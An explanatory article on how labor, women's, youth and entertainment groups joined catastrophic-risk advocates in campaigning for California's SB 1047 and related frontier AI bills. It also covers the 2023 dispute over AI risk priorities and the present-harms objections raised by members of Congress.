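# Alliances between present-harm and catastrophic-risk advocates on frontier AI bills

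## The two groups of advocates and the bills they met over

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that puts duties on the developers of the most capable AI models to prevent catastrophic harm. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in California, New York and the United States Congress considered several of them, including California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Organizations that fear disasters from advanced AI campaigned for these bills, and so did some labor unions, youth groups, women's organizations and child-safety groups whose main concern is harm that AI already does. In 2023, researchers and advocates working on present harms and those working on catastrophic risks had argued publicly over which danger governments should deal with first, and the argument continued when legislatures took up the bills.

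### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and present harms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. In 2023 debates, the usual example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. A law needs a more precise test, and the California bills used computing power. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarizes the March 2024 version of that bill, which covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. A year later, SB 53 kept the number but applied it to developers. The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one model on that scale. Computing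 power is only a proxy for capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death, mass injury or very large damage from an AI model, and each bill sets its own threshold. The early version of SB 1047 counted mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human. It also counted threats of comparable severity. In July 2025, SB 53 set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident or course of conduct; later amendments changed it. One example of a catastrophic risk is a model giving someone expert-level help in making and releasing a biological weapon. SB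 53's list of dangerous capabilities also included evading the control of a developer or user, which people in the field call loss of control.

Present harms are harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, misinformation, job loss and harm to children. In the spring of 2023, an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled against automated firing and opaque algorithmic pay in a case about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The AI Now Institute, a New York organization that studies the social consequences of AI, cited the decision that April as a model for others. A frontier bill does not cover a driver dismissed by software, because the software is far smaller than a frontier model and the loss of a job falls far below the bill's damage threshold.

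### The dispute of 2023

The quarrel became public on March 22, 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The signatories raised both present and catastrophic harms, asking whether society should let machines fill its information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and whether it should risk losing control of civilization. The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), which likened language models to parrots that string together plausible words without understanding what they mean.

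Several of those authors rejected the letter in a Reuters article published on March 31, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, objected that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Overlooking harms already under way, she said, was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender also criticized the letter, and Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called some of its claims "unhinged". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose research the letter also cited, did not fit neatly on either side. She had argued that present uses of AI could already affect decisions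 about nuclear war and climate change, and that AI did not need to reach human-level intelligence to make those dangers worse.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the catastrophic-risk advocates' best-known document, a one-sentence statement calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be "a global priority" alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the same release the center called it crucial to address harms that people around the world already feel. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that it would be reckless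 either to ignore present harms or to look only at them. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

The AI Now Institute, several of whose members had advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had a different concern. In April 2023 its researchers named the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry as the core problem with AI. They wanted limits on data collection, tougher merger review, curbs on the surveillance of workers, and bans on some uses, such as software that claims to read employees' emotions. They also wanted companies to prove that their systems do no harm, rather than leave the public to discover the damage afterwards.

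That last demand is close to what catastrophic-risk advocates wanted. The pause letter's signers wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they could be confident of the effects, and an early version of SB 1047 required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities. The two sides differed over which harms a company should have to rule out. They also differed over audits, since the pause letter's signers wanted a strong system of outside auditing, while AI Now thought audits were a poor choice of main policy because they leave the big companies' power intact.

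On October 25, 2023, Encode Justice, a movement of nearly 900 young people, and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, sent congressional leaders a letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023). They asked Congress to reject the "false choice" between documented harms and catastrophic threats, and proposed a federal license for advanced AI under which independent evaluators would test for bias, discrimination and manipulation as well as for loss of control and help with weapons. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, had already expressed doubts about licensing in remarks that appear in the institute's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*. Myers West expected a box-checking exercise after which companies would carry on as before and face no real liability.

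### The present-harms-first objection

One argument against frontier bills combines three claims: that the bills pursue speculative dangers, that they neglect demonstrated ones, and that they delay action on those demonstrated dangers. Each claim could be true even if the other two were false.

- The evidence for catastrophe is weak.
- Attention and political effort are limited, so work on catastrophe displaces work on present harms.
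- Talk of catastrophe serves the companies that build AI.

Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, made the most forceful version of the argument about evidence in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argued that language models produce fluent text but neither understand nor reason, and that the research suggesting otherwise is bad. In their view, much of it comes from companies or industry-funded academic groups, nobody can reproduce it, and its tests do not measure what they are supposed to measure. Their example was OpenAI's report that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, which outsiders could not check because OpenAI would not disclose the data. They contrasted this research with present harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination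 in housing and health care. Civil-society groups that attended Britain's AI Safety Summit that November made the same contrast in a joint statement, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, and pointed to a decade of evidence on existing systems.

A narrower form of the claim is that mass death is possible but superintelligence has little to do with it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives the example of a flawed and rather stupid system wired into nuclear weapons. Either form of the claim is about what the evidence showed at a given time, and models and evidence both change. The claim also doesn't settle what lawmakers should do. Bender and Hanna wanted regulation, but aimed at other things. In 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described critics who thought the evidence was too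 thin to justify regulation and who warned that premature safeguards could stifle innovation.

People who take catastrophic risk seriously can still object that work on it takes time away from present harms. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Myers West said the pause letter's focus "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), written by ethicists, attributes the distraction to contrast, because biased algorithms and privacy breaches look trifling next to human annihilation. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) makes a milder version of the argument, advising that most of our scarce time and energy go to more urgent AI risks while we still try to understand the existential one. In a legislature, the scarce resources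 would be committee time, advocates' budgets and a governor's willingness to sign technology bills. If the objection is right, frontier bills should take some of these away from bills on discrimination or deepfakes.

The civil-society groups at the British summit also argued that the laws, regulators and habits of enforcement that governments build for today's systems are the groundwork for handling later ones. By that reasoning, even someone who cares only about future dangers should want action on present harms first.

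*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete for it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It added that talk of doomsday lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk. Myers West thought such talk also let companies postpone accountability, because a company that discusses the dangers of a hypothetical future system is not discussing its liability for the one it sells. The claim about the companies does not require bad faith. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who thought the extinction statement was a bluff, told Popular Science that most of the signers meant well. But the claim does imply that companies would be more comfortable with talk of catastrophe, and with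 rules about it, than with rules about what their products do now.

The next month, Huw Price, a philosopher, and Matthew Connelly, a historian, replied to *Nature* in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They counted the journal among the critics who want to push the question of existential risk aside or into the distant future. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, raised the critics' objection in a letter about SB 1047.

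### How outside groups act on a state bill

In California, the legislator whose name is on a bill is called its author. Its sponsor is whoever developed the bill and campaigns for it, often an outside organization (Micheli, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, 2024). In Congress, "sponsor" means the legislator.

Bills sponsored by outside groups are more likely to become law. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* searched 20,214 bill analyses from the 2013–2014 session and found that 67 percent of bills with a listed sponsor became law, compared with 43 percent of all bills. *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) reports that from 1993 to 2014, outside groups sponsored 40 percent of the bills introduced and more than 60 percent of those enacted. Sponsored bills were still more likely to pass after statistical matching with similar bills. This may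 be partly because capable groups choose winnable bills and experienced legislators to carry them. The figures are incomplete because naming a sponsor is voluntary and some legislators would rather not admit that an outsider wrote their bill.

Groups that did not write a bill can register a position by sending a letter to the committee that will hear it. Committee staff then write an analysis for the members that lists supporters and opponents, usually with a short account of their reasons. For most readers that list is the main public evidence of who was on which side, but it has gaps. Under the California Senate Elections and Constitutional Amendments Committee's *Policy on Support and Opposition Letters*, staff list only plain support or opposition, leave out conditional positions, and assume that a group's position is unchanged unless it writes again. Practices differ in other committees.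 The Assembly analysis of SB 53 reports that the California Chamber of Commerce would oppose the bill unless its author amended it, while the California Senate Appropriations Committee lists no positions.

The letters are public records, but the Legislature does not post them online, so anyone who wants one has to ask for it. Two members introduced bills in February 2026 to change this, according to CalMatters (2026). Jerry Hill, a former state senator, complained to CalMatters that some committee staff slant their analyses, so a committee analysis's summary of a group's reasons is weaker evidence than the group's letter.

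Letters from a diverse set of groups may help a bill get through committee. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024), in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, studied 1,914 California Assembly bills on the effects of climate change from 2001 to 2020. Of these bills, 41 percent failed in committee and only 2 percent lost a floor vote. Bills with more diverse letter writers were more likely to get through committee, even after the researchers allowed for lobbying, and the relationship was strongest where well-established organizations lobbied little. Their explanation is that legislators who hear from unlike groups infer that demand for the bill is broad. A frontier AI bill backed by a nurses' union and an AI-safety nonprofit would have this kind of support, though the study is about climate policy and its evidence is a correlation.

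After both houses pass a bill, groups write again, this time to the governor, to ask for a signature or a veto. The governor can sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it, and a two-thirds vote in each house can override a veto, according to CALBO's *Overview of Legislative Process*. A veto message gives the governor's reasons. The message and every amended version of the bill are public, according to the California Legislature's *A Guide for Accessing*.

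A letter shows the reason a group chose to state, but the group may have had others. Comparing two versions of a bill shows a concession, but not always who won it. When the Assembly privacy committee proposed annual outside audits for SB 53, its staff traced the idea to an expert group that the governor had convened, so an organization that had asked for audits could not claim credit based on the text alone. Neither a letter nor an amendment shows why a legislator voted yes. Steve Glazer, another former state senator, told CalMatters that a lot of influencing "happens in the shadows", in conversations that leave no record. Legislators sometimes explain their votes afterwards, which is useful, but they too may have had reasons they chose not to state.

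## SB 1047: the sponsors, unions and women's groups behind it

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, carried SB 1047 through the California Legislature in 2024. Three organizations with different aims sponsored it, and by late September several unions, two women's groups and well over a hundred entertainers had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the two women's groups wrote letters that a journalist later published, so their stated reasons are easier to establish than those of most listed supporters.

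### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as some models made by retraining one of these. Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included a procedure for testing for "critical harm". The bill set the threshold for such harm at about the same level as the early version had.

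Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause such harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, not those that others had downloaded and were running.

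The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $10 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

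Developers could not punish employees who reported violations or unreasonable risks to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. The protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who assessed a model's risks. Developers had to provide an anonymous way to report problems internally.

The bill's list of critical harms did not include discrimination, job loss or deepfakes. It also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for academics, people from open-source development and the AI industry, and experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. The bill reserved no seats for labor, women's or civil-rights organizations. The whistleblower rules were almost the only part of the bill of direct use to union members.

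### The three sponsors

Wiener got the idea for SB 1047 at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future, according to a New York Times report that Scott Alexander quoted on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander supported the bill, and most of his account of the campaign comes from anonymous supporters.

One sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the nonprofit that had published the 2023 statement on extinction. Fortune (2024) reported that the center's money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with existential risk from AI. The center cited recent warnings in its argument for the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee printed in April 2024. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission had warned that unchecked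 AI could lead to a financial meltdown, and scientists from the United States and China had called for "red lines" around some kinds of AI development. METR, a nonprofit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, thought it was no longer obvious that the next generation of models would be unable to copy itself or cause a catastrophe. The center wanted developers to check for such dangers before release, and the bill would have required them to test for them.

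Encode Justice came to the bill from the present-harm side of the 2023 dispute. Sneha Revanur, then a high-school student in California, founded it in 2020 to campaign against Proposition 25, a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with predictions of which defendants were likely to reoffend or miss court. Such predictions often come from software, and Encode was concerned that the software would repeat the racial bias in the records it relied on. Voters rejected the measure that November. By October 2023, when it wrote to Congress jointly with the Future of Life Institute, the group was also raising loss of control and AI-assisted weapons, alongside bias and discrimination.

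Six months later, Encode's case for SB 1047 was almost entirely about dangerous capabilities. In the passage the Senate committee printed, the group asked for testing before release, protection against hackers, limits on any hazardous abilities the tests revealed, and monitoring afterwards. It pointed out that models of the size the bill covered did not yet exist. It did not mention bias or present the bill as a remedy for algorithmic injustice.

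Encode had its own reason to care about future disasters, since its members would live through more of the future. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, gave this reason in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Gandhi said AI was too powerful to release in a way that made "youth inherit a world bearing the costs of what gets broken". The examples were a disrupted financial system, a power grid failure and biological weapons.

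The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, was a progressive nonprofit concerned about market power. It told the Senate committee that AI was among the most concentrated markets in America, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlling access to cloud computing and large models. Because those companies also owned businesses that supplied the AI industry or bought from it, they could give some competitors better prices than others, and small firms would lose out. The AI Now Institute had described the core problem with AI in similar terms in 2023, but it proposed different remedies.

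The early version of SB 1047 would have given the group a remedy by requiring cloud providers and frontier developers to publish uniform prices and barring them from discriminating among customers. These rules have no obvious connection with bioweapons and were included because one of the bill's sponsors cared about competition.

### How CalCompute joined the bill

CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, was meant to address the same complaint. The committee's staff illustrated the problem with figures from the Washington Post. Meta planned to acquire 350,000 of the specialized chips used for AI, while Stanford's natural language processing group had 68. In 2022, industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models and academics produced three. A public cluster would let researchers, startups and community groups work on large models without asking a technology company for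 access. Wiener argued that wider participation would help align AI with "the values and needs of California communities".

Alexander credits Economic Security California Action with the idea for CalCompute and explains its place in the bill by writing, "Apparently someone made some kind of deal". By this account, the bill combined the group's wish list with the safety advocates'. Alexander did not witness a deal and does not name anyone who did. The bill's text is consistent with one, since the testing duties and CalCompute could each have worked without the other.

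The drafters did adapt the CalCompute cluster to the rest of the bill. One of its main purposes was research into the safe deployment of large models, so a safety advocate could want it too. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, was interested enough to ask for limits on private donations to the cluster, because it feared that regulated companies would fund it and gain influence over the regulators. Even the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill and dismissed its catastrophic scenarios as "speculative fiction", commended the inclusion of CalCompute.

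The CalCompute provision shrank as the bill advanced. In March, the bill required the state's Department of Technology to create the cluster. In June, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 1047, Wiener agreed to keep working on a plan to place it within California's university system. The final text required a group of experts to design a framework for a cluster and report to the Legislature by January 1, 2026, but only if the Legislature set aside money in a budget. Eight business and free-market groups complained in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* that CalCompute had become "a mere feasibility study" and might never exist.

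The final text also omitted the rules on uniform pricing. Economic Security California Action had therefore lost one of its two demands and kept a weak form of the other, but it continued to campaign for the bill. When the bill passed the Assembly, the group's director, Teri Olle, urged Newsom to sign it. In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Olle said it was time to hold big technology companies accountable for "their outsized influence and unchecked power". By then the bill consisted mostly of safety duties, which Olle was defending as a check on corporate power.

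### When the unions joined

The first union on record as a supporter is the Iron Workers, whose California district council was on the Senate Judiciary Committee's list of supporters for the April 2, 2024 hearing. The committee's summary mentions "labor organizations", but the list contains only this one. Most of the other supporters were AI-safety groups and small technology companies, though the list also included Indivisible CA Statestrong, a progressive network.

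It is harder to tell when the larger organizations joined. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), with nearly two million members, and the Latino Community Foundation had endorsed the bill by September 11, when a news report listed them as supporters. The sponsors named the California Federation of Labor Unions and the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) as allies in a list released with their statements on the September 29 veto. Any of the four may have joined weeks or months earlier.

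The sponsors' list doesn't include reasons for supporting the bill, and the Senate committee gave none for the Iron Workers. Unions had worried publicly that AI would eliminate jobs, but SB 1047 did not address job losses. Its clearest overlap with ordinary union business was the whistleblower rules, which protected workers from retaliation and gave the Labor Commissioner a role. This connection is an inference from the bill's text, and these unions may have cared more about something else, such as checking the power of large companies or helping allies who would help them on other bills.

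The sponsors also counted ParentsTogether, a parents' organization, and more than 100 youth leaders in the coalition. They reported that over 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September and that over 7,000 people signed a petition run by Accountable Tech, a group critical of the technology industry. These figures come from the campaign's organizers, but they show that it extended well beyond AI researchers.

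### The letters from SAG-AFTRA, NOW and Fund Her

Garrison Lovely obtained letters to Newsom from three newer supporters of SB 1047 and published them on September 11 in The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety*. The letters came from SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers; the National Organization for Women (NOW), the largest feminist organization in the United States, with around 500,000 members; and Fund Her, a political action committee that helped elect 12 progressive women in California in 2022.

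All three raised AI's potential for catastrophe. SAG-AFTRA accurately described the bill as imposing a duty to test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of bioweapons. So the union knew it was supporting a frontier bill, not a bill about performers.

The union wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", citing its members' experience of nonconsensual deepfake pornography and the theft of performers' likenesses. It then argued that lawmakers have a duty to "protect our members and the public", and called SB 1047 "a measured first step". The bill would not have stopped any deepfakes, so these examples don't support it directly. They could still support it indirectly, because if companies released image and voice generators without preventing an easily foreseen abuse, their assurances about more powerful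 systems deserve less trust. Performers can speak from experience about that abuse, but they have no special knowledge of the risks from more powerful systems, such as bioweapons.

Christian Nunes, the president of NOW, wrote that the dangers experts had described "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". This is clearly true of nonconsensual deepfakes, which NOW had earlier supported banning. It is less obvious for a pandemic or a failed power grid, where the claim would have to rest on the fact that people with less money, worse health care or dependents to look after cope worse with almost any disaster. Still, Nunes used concern about inequality as a reason to prevent catastrophes, whereas critics of the pause letter in 2023 had used it as a reason to stop talking about them.

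Both women's groups relied heavily on expert warnings. NOW said it was moved by specialists' accounts of "how dangerous this incredible technology can be" when companies develop it irresponsibly. Fund Her wrote of a race to build "the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be too late for safety rules. Neither group claimed to have judged the technical question itself, which is reasonable, but the experts disagreed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047. Fortune's list of the bill's critics included Yann LeCun, the chief scientist at Meta, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, who had founded Google Brain.

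Valerie McGinty, Fund Her's president, told Lovely that people should listen to the experts who cared more about the public's wellbeing, and not to executives who were "skimping on AI safety". This test is crude, because having money at stake doesn't determine whether someone is right, but it explains how an organization with no AI laboratory could decide whose warnings to believe. Her view was the reverse of a common suspicion in 2023 that the warnings themselves served the industry.

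Both women's groups also compared AI with social media. McGinty said that social media had done children "incredible harm" and that the damage was hard to reverse. "We won't be stuck playing catch up again if Governor Newsom signs," she wrote. If lawmakers deal with demonstrated harms first, the law will arrive after the damage. Fund Her had watched that happen with social media and thought it a bad way to govern. The comparison doesn't establish that frontier models will turn out as badly as social media, only that waiting for proof can allow harm that is hard to undo.

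In NOW's letter, Nunes also reminded Newsom that women had voted for him partly because of his record on reproductive rights, equal pay and family leave, and argued that California's standards would "change the world". In an interview, Nunes described SB 1047 as part of a broader project to hold big technology companies accountable. Lovely inferred that the three groups saw strategic value in joining the coalition, since the bill was not designed for their central concerns. The reporter's inference is plausible, but Nunes's interview remark is the only statement from the groups that comes close to saying so.

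### September 2024

None of these letters can have changed the bill's text. The California Chamber of Commerce's vote record (CalChamber, 2024) shows that the Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on August 28 and that the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9 the next day, after which nobody could amend the bill. (Wiener's office announced the Assembly vote as 49 to 15.) The AI company Anthropic had intervened earlier, and a round of amendments directly addressed its complaints.

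At the time, SAG-AFTRA also wanted the governor to sign two bills on digital replicas, which are AI-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. Screen Daily reported that the union had sponsored both. One of them, AB 2602, passed the Senate 37 to 1 in late August. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, called it "one of our top legislative priorities" in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024).

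Under AB 2602, a contract clause that lets a producer use a digital replica for work the performer would have done in person is unenforceable unless it includes a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer was represented by a lawyer or union. AB 1836 bars producers from using a replica of a deceased performer without the estate's consent. Both bills grew out of the union's 118-day strike in 2023, in which AI was a major point of dispute.

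On September 10, SAG-AFTRA asked its followers on X to support SB 1047, and The Verge published the union's letter the next day. On September 17, Newsom signed the two replica bills at the union's Los Angeles headquarters beside its president, Fran Drescher, as KFI AM 640's *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024) reported that day. Drescher said at the signing that AI threatened workers "in all fields, in all industries everywhere", according to SAG-AFTRA. Newsom had still not decided about SB 1047. He told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill of this kind "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

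Supporters continued to pair SB 1047 with bills closer to their own interests. On September 19, a group of organizations sent Newsom a letter asking him to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which required AI developers to publish information about their training data. The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024) posted the letter. AB 2013 was the more immediate concern for voice actors because their recordings can end up in training data.

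On September 24, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published an open letter in support of SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) named Ava DuVernay, Shonda Rhimes, Pedro Pascal and Mark Ruffalo among the signatories, along with Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland. The signatories thanked Newsom for the replica laws and asked for a different kind of law, one they said was "about protecting everyone". They argued that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction, and cited a letter in which employees of the leading AI companies warned of biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

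They also appealed to Newsom as his supporters, writing, "We voted for you." Lovely's second article, The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*, noted that some signatories had campaigned against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom, and that J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected, among other things, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Wiener counted the alliance as a gain despite the veto, saying that Hollywood, women's groups and youth activists had "found their voice" on AI safety.

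### Why the actors supported the bill

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, doubted that the actors cared about its purpose. In a post that Alexander quoted, Ball wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA who knew little about catastrophic risk. "Some of them even dismiss the possibility," he wrote, and he attributed their support to "a more generalized dislike of technology in general and AI in particular".

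Alexander, although on the other side of the debate, had a similar impression of the union's first letter. It sounded to him as if SAG-AFTRA feared for its members' voices and jobs and would support almost any bill against AI, even one that had little to do with those fears. He thought the artists' open letter showed a more specific interest in existential risk.

The best evidence for Ball's view is a video by the comedian Adam Conover. Conover said that "a lot of what you hear about the robot uprising is fluff" and marketing, but that the billionaires running the industry were causing "real risks they are not doing enough to prevent". He dismissed one kind of catastrophe, but SB 1047 also covered people using AI to build weapons or attack a power grid, and someone who thinks the robot uprising is nonsense can still worry about those.

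Other supporters mixed catastrophic risks with present harms. In an Instagram post, Ruffalo said that AI could aid terrorist attacks, steal jobs and create deepfakes, according to the Daily Dot. Jobs and deepfakes had little to do with the bill, so Ball could fairly cite the post as an example of general grievance against AI, but Ruffalo did name one danger the bill was meant to prevent, terrorist attacks.

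The claim that the actors knew little is hard to test because there were more than 125 of them. Sean Astin, a member of the union's national board, sent Newsom a detailed letter arguing that SB 1047 was the only bill aimed at the largest models and computing clusters. Joseph Gordon-Levitt had been involved in effective altruism for years, by Alexander's account. Lovely also quoted someone in touch with the celebrities who said that many had read the whole bill and formed opinions on particular provisions, and that one of the signatories had written the open letter. This source was anonymous and sympathetic to the celebrities, so the testimony carries limited weight. But if a signatory did write the letter, the signatories did more than lend their names to Encode's campaign.

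Dislike of technology in general is the weakest part of Ball's explanation. The signatories wrote that they believed in "the dazzling potential of AI to be used for good", but this is weak evidence because they wanted the governor's signature and had reason to sound moderate. The union's record is stronger evidence against it. Its 2024 legislation list contained 18 other AI bills, federal and state, mainly on replicas, deepfakes, copyright and other matters of concern to entertainers. According to Lovely, SB 1047 was the first AI bill outside its own industry that the union had actively supported. California passed more than 40 AI bills that year, on subjects from self-driving trucks to election misinformation, so a union willing to support anything harmful to AI would have had many other bills to consider.

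Narrow self-interest is also a poor explanation for the timing. By September 24 the union's two bills were already law, so the performers could no longer help them by pressing a reluctant governor. Some of the celebrities suspected that Newsom had signed the replica bills to distract from a coming veto of "the big one", as Lovely's anonymous contact put it. After the veto, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt still argued in *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake* that AI safety was a real problem that people should attend to now.

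The actors most consistently said that they distrusted the companies. Conover blamed the billionaires, the open letter's signatories asked Newsom to stand up for more than "a few Silicon Valley giants", and the director Adam McKay called on him not to "cave to Big Tech". Jason Winston George, an actor who had helped negotiate the end of the 2023 strike, likened Hinton to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who regretted what he had built. George called performers "the canaries in the coal mine" and said that he did not fear AI but wanted guardrails on it. People could distrust the companies whether they knew a great deal or very little about catastrophic risk, and the actors shared this distrust with NOW, Fund Her and Economic Security California Action.

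## SB 1047: the present-harms objection and the answers to it

In August 2024, nine California Democrats in Congress publicly opposed SB 1047, and eight of them objected that the bill neglected harms AI was already causing. Wiener and Encode Justice replied the same month. The Legislature passed the bill anyway, and Newsom vetoed it in September for reasons that only partly matched that objection.

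### Lofgren's letter

Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, she wrote that SB 1047 seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Her examples of demonstrable risks were misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and workforce displacement.

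She also argued that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models, while discrimination and misinformation were "already a problem in our communities". To support the first point, she cited a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on open models, which anyone can download. She doubted that developers could do what the bill asked. Companies did not yet have a standardized test to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, and she said the federal guidance the bill relied on, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did not exist.

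Lofgren asked the Legislature to put SB 1047 aside for further study, which would not have addressed any of the five present harms she raised. She did not ask Wiener to add those harms to the bill. She also did not claim that the bill would delay action on present harms, or name any deepfake or discrimination bill that it was holding up.

Lofgren spent one paragraph of her three-page letter on the argument about present harms and gave more space to open models. She expected developers to stop releasing open models if the law made them liable for what other people did with the software, and she thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. But she supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, the parts of the bill that offered the most to Economic Security California Action and the unions.

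Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) sent Newsom and the legislative leaders their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* on the day Lofgren wrote hers. It warned of "severe risks posed by the next generation of AI" and called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Legislators therefore had opposite accounts of the danger from a senior member of Congress and from eminent researchers.

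Business groups quickly used Lofgren's argument. CalChamber (2024) reported her letter two days later, alongside a statement from university researchers who saw only "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits" in SB 1047. Industry groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) and pointed out that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties.

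### Khanna, Pelosi and the letter of eight

Ro Khanna, who represented part of Silicon Valley, issued a statement on August 13, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047*. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted him as favoring regulation "to protect workers and address potential risks", including misinformation, deepfakes and a widening gap in wealth. He objected to SB 1047 itself on other grounds. In the text in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, he agreed that legislation was necessary but expected this bill to be ineffective, to punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses, and to hurt "California's spirit of innovation".

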